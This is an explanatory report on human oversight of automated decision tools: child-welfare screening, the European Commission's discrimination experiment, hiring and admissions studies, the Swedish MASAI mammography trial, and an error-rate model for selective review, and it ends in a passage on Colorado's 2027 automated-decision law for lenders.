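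The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool and argued in *The Devil is in the Details* that design choices can amount to policy decisions. Using one child's score to represent a whole household seems a good example. According to *Incident 502*, a database entry on the audit, the ACLU found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled members. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter article, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings.

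The county was still using the tool in October 2026. Allegheny County DHS says in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the score supports professional judgement and does not replace it, and that the county has advised other places considering similar tools.

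## The European Commission's experiment on human overseers and discrimination

In Allegheny County, researchers could see how staff treated wrong scores only because the software had a fault, whereas the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service, gave people biased advice on purpose. In the summer of 2023 it asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. It randomly assigned 477 of them to receive advice from a discriminatory AI, 474 to receive advice from a fair one, and 460 to receive none. The professionals did not follow the AI advice very often, and they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

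### Hiring people to add up numbers

The applicants were 528 real members of the public in the two countries, who did two tasks in February 2023. In the first, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and managed 61 on average. In the second, they received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how much to give back. They could keep all of it, but on average they gave back 108.

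Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) that they avoided invented applicants because professionals might not care about a choice they knew to be hypothetical, and because experimental economists try not to deceive participants. The professionals' choices also affected their earnings. A recruiter earned four points for every sum a hired applicant had got right, minus a 100-point wage paid to the applicant. A banker earned whatever the borrower gave back. A hundred points were worth €4.30. These payments rewarded the professionals for picking good performers, but not for being fair.

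The researchers used the applicants' results to train software that predicted who would do well. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which the professionals saw as an "interview" result. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair version left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried a standard toolkit for removing bias, but could not get it to protect both characteristics at once. Leaving them out gives only limited fairness, since income can partly stand in for gender, and experts at a later workshop questioned whether it was enough.

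Each professional first stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. They then saw 12 pairs of applicants, most of which differed in gender or nationality, and picked one applicant from each pair. Those with an AI also saw its grades for each characteristic and overall, ranging from two minuses to two pluses, which they were free to ignore. The instructions said whether the AI used gender and nationality, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

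The researchers measured how often people chose the applicant with the better grade, and how much gender and nationality affected an applicant's chances when the other characteristics were the same.

### What "55% of cases" means

The published summaries seem inconsistent about how often overseers followed the AI's advice. The EU Policy Lab, the JRC's policy team, wrote in its news article *Fair decision-making* (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues wrote in a conference abstract, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, that overseers followed the advice "in 55% of cases".

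In the full report, professionals chose the recommended applicant only 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, even when the applicants were two grades apart, the strongest recommendation the experiment allowed. Following the AI in one choice out of ten and choosing at random in the other nine would produce the same result. "Largely ignored" is therefore the better summary, although the AI's grades had a small effect of their own.

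The researchers had predicted that the fair AI would have more influence, but it didn't. The professionals also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite having read which one discriminated. Their reported reliance on the AI had no clear relation to how often they followed it, so a company may not learn much by asking its reviewers whether they depend on the software.

The professionals earned slightly less by ignoring the advice. With or without an AI, recruiters hired people who had solved about 60 sums on average, while the applicants recommended by the discriminatory AI averaged 65. The bankers' borrowers returned just under 110 points on average, compared with 120 for the borrowers that AI recommended. In both jobs, the professionals did about as well as if they had picked at random. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, however, because it was trained on the results of the same 528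 people it graded. Following it would have earned a recruiter only about 80 cents more, so recruiters had little financial incentive to study the grades.

### A bias against men and a bias against Italians

Without an AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing the woman roughly 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise identical. The fair AI removed this preference. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias, but doesn't mention that the bias was against men.

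The discriminatory AI pushed decisions the other way. In their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as discrimination against women. The full report's more detailed analysis finds this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female professionals.

German professionals were biased against Italian applicants when they decided alone, and they remained biased when they used the fair AI. Italian professionals had no such bias when they decided alone, but they too preferred German applicants when they used the discriminatory AI.

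People mostly ignored the AI's advice, but it could still change who got the job because the original biases were small. Influencing one choice in ten was enough to cancel or reverse them. The professionals rejected much of the discriminatory AI's advice, but they rejected the fair AI's advice just as often, so there is no sign that they recognised discrimination and corrected it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether a fair AI could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose an employer will hire a woman only if her work is at least two points better than a man's. Her work would be worth 7 points and the man's 6. An accurate AI shows the employer that the gap is only one point, so he hires the man. Without the AI, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The researchers found no sign of this effect, because people's stated preferences affected their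 choices about equally with and without an AI. But the test was weak, because an AI can improve people's judgement only if they use it, and these professionals chose no better with it than without it.

### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, seven of whom later joined online workshops. Most liked using AI at work, especially for organising and analysing data. They were more reluctant to let it guide important decisions and doubted that it could judge an interview.

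The interviewees generally put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair. One German interviewee asked whose perspective to take and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. Most did not know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI.

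The interviewees also wanted more information, such as a CV, the reasons for a grade and feedback on whether earlier decisions had turned out well. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't explain the behaviour of 1,411 people, especially since the experiment showed how little people know about their own reliance on AI. But the interviews do suggest that an overseer who notices discrimination may not think it is their job to object, and better software wouldn't solve that problem. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations require reasons for overrides and review those overrides for bias too, because a person can make a fair system's decisions less fair.

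### Earlier experiments with human corrections

In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), the economists Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova gave people a prediction task and let them adjust an algorithm's recommendations. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, which is nearly the opposite of what an overseer should do. Large errors then go uncorrected, while changes to recommendations that are almost right can't improve them much and may make them worse.

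Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse when people had to choose between options or when the AI was better than they were at the task. It tended to outperform both when people were creating something or were better than the AI at the task.

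These experiments used systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so their average is now mainly of historical interest. The last finding is still useful because it suggests that a reviewer who is worse than the software and has nothing to add will probably spoil some of its good decisions. It also fits the JRC's results, where both AIs were better than the professionals at choosing applicants and the professionals lost most of that advantage.

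### Admissions officers who saw one of two scores

Two studies from 2026 studied people doing their normal jobs. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university whose admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score predicted how likely the university was to admit the applicant, based on its past decisions.

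Because deliberately giving some applicants bad scores would have been unethical, the researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The models' scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, so an officer might see a 7 or a 4 for the same applicant.

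Which score officers happened to see made little difference. Showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, though it should have if officers were following the scores.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on the officers' decisions. This is probably right, but the study can't rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. The margin of error allows an increase of about one percentage point, and only about 4% of these applicants got in. A lucky score could therefore have raised someone's chances by up to a quarter.

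The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, which the score did not fully capture, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Both models were reasonable, so the study doesn't show whether the officers would have noticed an unfair score. Any officer who ignored the score would not have been influenced by it, fair or unfair.

### Recruiters and AI at a Danish job site

The most encouraging result comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for candidates. Since 2023, an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates for each job. They can check the list before searching for more people themselves, or skip the list.

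Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Among people with an available CV, they compared a woman's chance of being selected for a job with a man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.70 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

| Who selected the candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top candidates automatically | 0.70 |
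| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list: candidates taken from it | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who checked the list: candidates from their own later searches | 0.88 |
| Recruiters who checked the list: everyone they contacted | 0.85 |

People and AI together produced the most balanced lists, although women were still at a disadvantage. But the recruiters chose when to check the AI's list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from the jobs rather than the AI.

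A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. In jobs where recruiters checked the list, automatically contacting the AI's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71. The candidates that recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.79, so the recruiters did correct part of the AI's imbalance.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. This seems less likely given that the search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The AI may have learned from older decisions that recruiters made when they could see names and photos. If so, recruiters may have balanced the lists by judging more carefully who suited the job, much as Allegheny's screeners narrowed a racial gap without trying to.

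The ratio is a rough measure of fairness because it compares the selected candidates with everyone whose CV was available rather than with those qualified for the job. Kaya also works for Jobindex, which has an interest in showing that its process is fair.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from what the reviewers knew. The JRC deliberately gave its professionals the same information as the AI. This makes the comparison clean, but it also removes the main thing a human can add, which is information the AI lacks. The admissions officers, by contrast, had letters and essays, and the Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database.

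The task also differed from the participants' usual work. A recruiter's experience is little help in guessing who is good at arithmetic, and the interviewees found some of the applicants' characteristics irrelevant to their jobs. The results may therefore be weaker evidence about professional judgement than the participants' job titles suggest. They apply best to companies that show reviewers only the information the software has already used.

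When reviewers see the AI's output may also matter, but it's unclear from these studies how. The JRC's professionals saw the AI's grades together with the applicants. Jobindex's recruiters saw the AI's list first, which should have made it harder to think independently, yet their own searches afterwards were the most balanced of all. Perhaps the list had already given them the obvious candidates, so they looked for different ones. Having to do some work of their own could protect reviewers from the AI's influence even after they have seen its answer.

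Incentives in the JRC's experiment also differed from those in real workplaces. Participants lost nothing by discriminating, whereas a real bank could face a lawsuit. The JRC also did not reward speed, as real employers often do. Jobindex tells its recruiters to contact 15 to 25 relevant people per job and can see how those people respond, so its recruiters get some of the feedback that the JRC's interviewees wanted.

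Finally, the studies measured different things. A reviewer who ignores an accurate AI counts as a failure in Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison and as a success in the admissions study. In the JRC's study, that reviewer could be fair or unfair depending on their preferences. None of these results alone can show whether human oversight "works".

### Ben Green's case for institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials stay free to overrule the software, or that their involvement be meaningful, for example through training and explanations. All of them depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people generally can't do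 this reliably. They accept bad advice, override good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly.

He argues that the requirement can then do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly flags one claimant in five for fraud. Instead of having to defend the software, the office can say that a caseworker makes every final decision, even if the caseworker has three minutes per file and nearly always agrees with the software. The caseworker may also take the blame for the software's mistakes.

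Before using an algorithm, an agency would, under Green's proposal, have to explain why one is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits office would have to test whether its caseworkers catch wrong flags before relying on them as a safeguard.

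Gaudeul and colleagues agree that individual overseers need institutional oversight, but warn that this oversight can also fail if the institution's norms are biased. Their interviewees' loyalty to company policy suggests this is a real danger. Green's proposal partly addresses the danger by involving outsiders, but it was designed for governments. A private bank does not need voters' approval for its software, so a regulator would have to demand the evidence instead.

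Defenders of human oversight rightly point out that a caseworker can learn things by asking that approving a system in advance can't reveal, such as that a claimant's income fell last week because a factory closed. Institutions are better at spotting patterns across many cases, so the two kinds of oversight catch different mistakes. Much of the evidence against overseers comes from experiments that gave them no independent information, so it doesn't show that reviewers who have such information are useless.

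Another argument for human involvement doesn't depend on accuracy. *Better Together?* connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. Someone who loses a loan or a job may reasonably want to talk to a person who can answer for the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software.

This reply justifies keeping human reviewers, but not assuming that they make a bad system safe. Green doesn't want to abolish them either, but he wants institutions to prove that they help before relying on them. The Jobindex data suggest that some institutions could at least begin to provide that proof. Cigna would have had a much harder time if it had needed to show in advance that its doctors could catch wrong denials.

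## A Swedish breast-screening trial and the arithmetic of selective review

Swedish researchers have produced the kind of proof that Ben Green asks for, at least for one arrangement of human review. In their MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which included more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two examined it. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. A company that can't check every automated decision could divide its reviewers' time in a similar way. Whether this reduces its errors depends on how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers overrule it when it is right.

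### One reader or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Radiologists who do this work are in short supply, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

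In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. A radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of the program on 117,709 older Norwegian examinations in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program gave about a tenth of them the top score of 10. Of these, 61 per 1,000 involved a cancer that radiologists found at screening or that was diagnosed within two years. The rate among the rest was 1.9 per 1,000, so a second reader's time is far more useful on the top tenth.

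### Cancers found and cancers missed

The table gives the trial's main results. A false positive is a woman who was recalled for more tests but did not have cancer. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
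| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with practically the same number of false positives.

The interval cancers are the more important test, because they include the cancers that a missing second reader might have caught. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% more, so the new method narrowly passed. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the difference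 could be due to chance. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were large or aggressive, which is encouraging, but the researchers report this only descriptively.

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. However, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of 420 cancers compared with 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Standard reading would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next round, and finding them earlier is the purpose of screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

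### What a company can learn from it

This is still better evidence than most companies have about their own reviewers. The trial compared two complete ways of working in an ordinary screening programme and assigned women to them at random. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, which gave the trial a check on the radiologists that did not depend on their own judgement. Allegheny County has no such check on its decisions not to investigate families.

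However, the trial both removed the second reader from most images and gave readers marks on the images. Removing a reader can't by itself find more cancers, so the gain must have come from the marks or from closer attention to the images that scored 10. The marks may also have helped single readers find cancers that a second reader would have caught. A company that copies the routing without giving its reviewers similar help has less reason to expect the same result.

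Other trials have combined radiologists and software differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial in which software replaced one of the two radiologists for every image, and detection was no worse. In a Korean study, radiologists working without a second reader found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review calculates an average effect across these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the three were designed to answer different questions.

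A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, supports routing by risk more directly. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports that software picked out women at high risk whose mammograms radiologists had judged normal. Of these women, 1,315 were randomly assigned to have an extra MRI scan or no extra scan. Over 27 months, cancer was found late in 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other. If the groups were equally large, this is about three women against 17, and with such small numbers the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The extra check worked well, probably because an MRI scan shows things that a mammogram does not. In the European Commission's experiment, by contrast, the overseers had only the information the AI had.

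Companies may lack the trained reviewers and the feedback that breast clinics have. Radiologists train for years to read mammograms, while a fraud reviewer may have had a week's training. Doctors can also agree on whether a woman has cancer, and a biopsy usually gives the answer within weeks of a recall. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it sees only the mistakes among the people it hired.

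Companies also want to automate more than the trial did. *MASAI* kept one human reader for every image, whereas a company usually hopes that nobody will need to look at the easy cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tested such an arrangement for moderating online content, because there are too many decisions for people to make them all. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a comparable proposal for Norwegian screening, in which radiologists would read only the images that the software rates as high risk. On past examinations, it would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This may be acceptable, but MASAI doesn't show that it is, since no woman in that trial depended on software alone.

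### When review removes more mistakes than it adds

A company can work out whether review helps from three numbers. Let *e* be the share of automated decisions that are wrong. Let *h* be the catch rate, the share of these that reviewers correct, and let *f* be the false reversal rate, the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. After review, two kinds of mistake remain. The reviewers have missed some of the software's mistakes, which make up *e*(1 − *h*) of all decisions, and they have added some of their own, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

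*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

Even specialists make false reversals. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Such errors are easy to forget because people tend to think of review as a second chance to get things right.

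Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions and reverse 3% of the right ones. Because there are 19 times as many right decisions as wrong ones, the reviewers correct 200 mistakes but add 285, raising the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

Now suppose the software can also rank its decisions by risk. In the riskiest fifth, 20% of decisions are wrong, compared with 1.25% in the rest.

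| Decisions | Number | Wrong before review | Corrected | Wrongly reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 48 | 288 |
| The rest | 8,000 | 100 | 40 | 237 | 297 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |

If the company reviews only the riskiest fifth of decisions, 288 mistakes remain in that fifth and the 100 among the other decisions are unchanged, for a total of 388, or 3.88%. The same reviewers, with the same skill, now leave fewer mistakes than the software would alone, and they review only a fifth of the decisions.

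Rearranging the condition shows that a group of cases is worth reviewing if its error rate is above *f*/(*h* + *f*), which is about 7% with these reviewers. The error rate is well above this in the riskiest fifth of cases and well below it in the rest. If a new version of the software cut the error rate in the riskiest fifth to 6%, reviewing those cases would add slightly more mistakes than it removed, unless the reviewers improved too.

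*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw partly on the same information. It proves that, beyond some level of capability, the AI alone does better than a person, whether or not the person has its help. If the two have nearly the same information, the AI reaches that threshold as soon as it is better than the person working alone. The proof assumes that people keep treating the advice as independent. A company can raise the threshold by giving reviewers information the software lacks.

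An office still has to measure *h* and *f*, however clever its formula for combining the two judgements. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several probability estimates into one yes-or-no verdict. It proves that such a rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the least accurate participant only if it essentially always follows the same participant. Combining judgements can still work well in a particular office, but someone has to check that it does.

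### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. In breast screening, a false positive means worry and more tests, but a missed cancer can kill. If *A* is the cost of leaving a wrong decision in place and *B* is the cost of reversing a right one, review is worthwhile when

*ehA* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fB*

Suppose the 10,000 decisions in the example are an online marketplace's suspensions of sellers for fraud. A wrong suspension costs an honest seller $400, and letting a fraudster back in costs the marketplace's customers $100. Reviewing every suspension saves 200 honest sellers $80,000 and lets 285 fraudsters back in, which costs customers $28,500. With these costs, the review is worth doing even though it increases the number of mistakes.

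Reviewing only the riskiest fifth is still better. It saves $59,200, while reviewing the rest loses $7,700. The low-risk cases would be worth reviewing only if a wrong suspension cost at least about six times as much as a wrong reinstatement, rather than four times. If reviewers' wages come to $5 a case, the benefit of reviewing everything falls from $51,500 to $1,500, while the benefit of reviewing only the riskiest fifth falls to $49,200.

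The result also depends on whose costs the company counts. The seller bears the $400 cost, and a marketplace that ignores it will conclude that review is a waste of money. Where software both approves and refuses people, the company should do separate calculations for approvals and refusals, because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals hurt different people and reviewers may be better at spotting one than the other.

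### Checking the cases nobody reviews

Selective review depends on the risk score, and the software can give a very low score to an examination that involves cancer. In the Norwegian data, about 80,000 examinations had scores from 1 to 7, which count as low risk, and 93 of these involved cancer. Radiologists had found 32 of the 93 at screening, including five with the lowest possible score. If nobody had read the low-risk images, screening would have missed all 32.

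A low rate can also mean many cases when the group is large. According to UA.News' *Sweden*, the software in the MRI trial classed 4,555 of 59,810 women as high risk, and cancer was found late in slightly under three per 1,000 of the low-risk women. If this rate held for everyone outside the high-risk group, around 160 of them would have had late cancers. The high-risk group would have had about 119 late cancers without MRI. Although the software selected well, most of the late cancers were probably among the women it did not select.

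A company therefore needs to check a random sample of its low-risk cases, because appeals are a poor guide to the error rate, as they were with the insurers' denials. If the marketplace checks 400 of its 8,000 low-risk suspensions, it should find about five mistakes. If it finds 20, the score isn't working as the company thought.

This check needs a more careful method than ordinary review. With a catch rate of 40% and a false reversal rate of 3%, the ordinary reviewers would correct two of the five mistakes and wrongly reverse 12 good decisions. From these 14 reversals, the company would conclude that 3.5% of its low-risk decisions were wrong, almost three times the true figure. It would be better to have two people judge each sampled case independently, without seeing the score and with more information than usual, for example from a call to the seller. This is expensive per case, but there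 are only 400 cases.

Even a good sample can miss a small group. Suppose the software wrongly suspends all 20 sellers who recently changed their surname and assigns high confidence to each decision. A sample of one case in 20 has more than a one-in-three chance of missing them all. Checking a new sample every month makes the company much more likely to notice the error.

Regular samples are also necessary because the scores change. Larsen and colleagues found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But 11 cancers found at screening dropped from the top score to a lower one, so under MASAI's rule they would have lost their second reader. The newer version was no better at giving interval cancers the top score. The cases a system reads can also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for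 breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, the new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the risk thresholds needed resetting.

### Reviewers change with their workload

The formula treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but both depend on reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers who have one minute for each of 10,000 cases would have five minutes for each of 2,000. If the extra time raises their catch rate from 40% to 60% and lowers their false reversal rate from 3% to 2%, the total error rate falls to 2.92%. Routing can therefore help both by choosing better cases to review and by giving reviewers more time for each one.

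Hurried reviewers may agree with everything. Both *h* and *f* are then close to zero, and the error rate stays about the same as the software's alone. Bulk approval like that at Cigna may therefore add few new mistakes, but it costs money and gives the impression that somebody is checking.

The mix of cases also affects how reviewers judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a study in which radiologists read 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, without AI, they caught 81% but cleared only 67%. People who expect to find problems find more of them, including some that aren't there. Reviewers who see only the riskiest fifth may do the same. If they caught 40% of the wrong decisions, they would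 do more harm than good once they reversed more than 10% of the correct ones.

The software's output can also lower the catch rate in cases where the software is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than real software would be, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem. In a study of ten British readers, the typical reader caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when reading without the AI, but 39% when using it. A low score may similarly reassure a reviewer, which is another reason to hide it from the people who check the random sample.

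Reviewers' skill may also fade. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for growths in the bowel. In the three months after their clinics introduced AI, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% in the three months before. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not be the cause. But a company that measured its reviewers' catch rate before installing the software would be unwise to assume that rate still holds a year later.

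## Designing a human review step for a lender under Colorado's rules

Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show that its reviewers had made a difference. Companies in Colorado may soon need similar evidence. The state's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under rules that the attorney general's department adopted on 19 November 2026, the state will presume that a score influenced a decision if the person making the decision saw it. The law covers lending, and lenders make thousands of similar decisions a month and could learn from the results.

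### What the law covers

SB 26-189 replaced a 2024 law that Colorado never put into effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about someone. It applies when the output materially influences a decision about that person's access to loans, work, housing, education, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome.

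The law applies to companies of any size and to nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026), so a lender could owe someone an explanation for refusing a repayment plan as well as for refusing the loan.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's, but they cover only software that a business uses without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A lender whose reviewers meet this test is outside the California rules. Colorado has no such general exception, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains,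 so a lender may have to comply even if a person checks every output.

California's SB 947 deals with discipline and dismissal at work, so it doesn't concern loan applicants. It is more relevant to the lender's reviewers, if the lender decides whom to dismiss partly by using software that measures their speed.

### When a score counts as an influence

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted rules, which presume material influence if the software produced a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviewed it before or during the decision. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score.

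The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, authority and expertise to conduct their own review. A decision that went against the software's output also counts as evidence. The hiring manager could probably rebut the presumption with records of the interviews and work samples, but a manager who simply hired the top name on a ranked list could not.

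An earlier draft, from October, presumed influence only if the output was also "consistent with the outcome". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this would apply to a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons. The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, no longer seems to require agreement. If so, the presumption is now wider, and the reviewer in Crenshaw's example still needs records to escape it.

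Crenshaw is right that a score and a decision can agree without one causing the other. But only the company knows what its reviewers did, and companies tend to overstate how much their reviewers decide. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that most employers it examined thought their recruitment software only supported human decisions, while the evidence suggested that the software was making the decisions. The presumption is also less severe than it sounds, because it determines only whether the law's duties apply, not whether the company discriminated.

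Rebutting the presumption is probably not worth much effort for a lender. The lender would have to do it case by case, and could not do it at all for applicants whom the software refuses on its own. It would be simpler to treat every refusal as covered and keep the records anyway, because they also help the lender find out whether its reviewers make good decisions.

### The right to a human review

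After a refusal, the lender has 30 days to explain the software's role to the applicant. It can use the notices that federal credit law already requires, provided they contain the information Colorado requires. If the applicant asks for more information, the lender must provide it within 15 days. If the applicant asks for a human review, the lender must confirm the request within 10 days and give a result within 45. Under the rules, AI "may not assist" in that review.

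It is less clear which ordinary software a reviewer may still use. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the October draft allowed tools that only summarise, organise or translate information, provided they were not automated decision-making technology. The cautious choice is to give the reviewer the original documents and no AI summary. This also avoids the risk that a summary repeats the mistake the applicant is complaining about.

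The lender must offer a review only where one is commercially reasonable. The relevant factors include the possible harm to the applicant, the cost, whether a review is technically feasible, and whether qualified people are available. A lender that refuses a review on these grounds must support the refusal with specific evidence. Under the October draft, the state would have presumed a review reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as food or shelter. Most personal loan denials would not meet that description, so whether a review was reasonable would depend on the ordinary factors.

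Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which gives applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected.

Enforcement is also on hold because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until about 17 December, 28 days after the rules are adopted, to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The rules become final 20 days after publication, so a lender will probably have duties in January that nobody can yet enforce. Once enforcement begins, the department says, it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind it.

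### Which of 10,000 applications people should read

Suppose a lender in Denver receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month. Its software predicts whether each applicant will repay and proposes approving 6,000 and refusing 4,000. The lender can afford 2,000 human reviews a month.

| Type of review | Reviews a month | Minutes each | Hours (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 1,600 | 10 | 267 |
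| On appeal | 200 | 20 | 67 |
| Random audit (100 cases, two readers each) | 200 | 20 | 67 |
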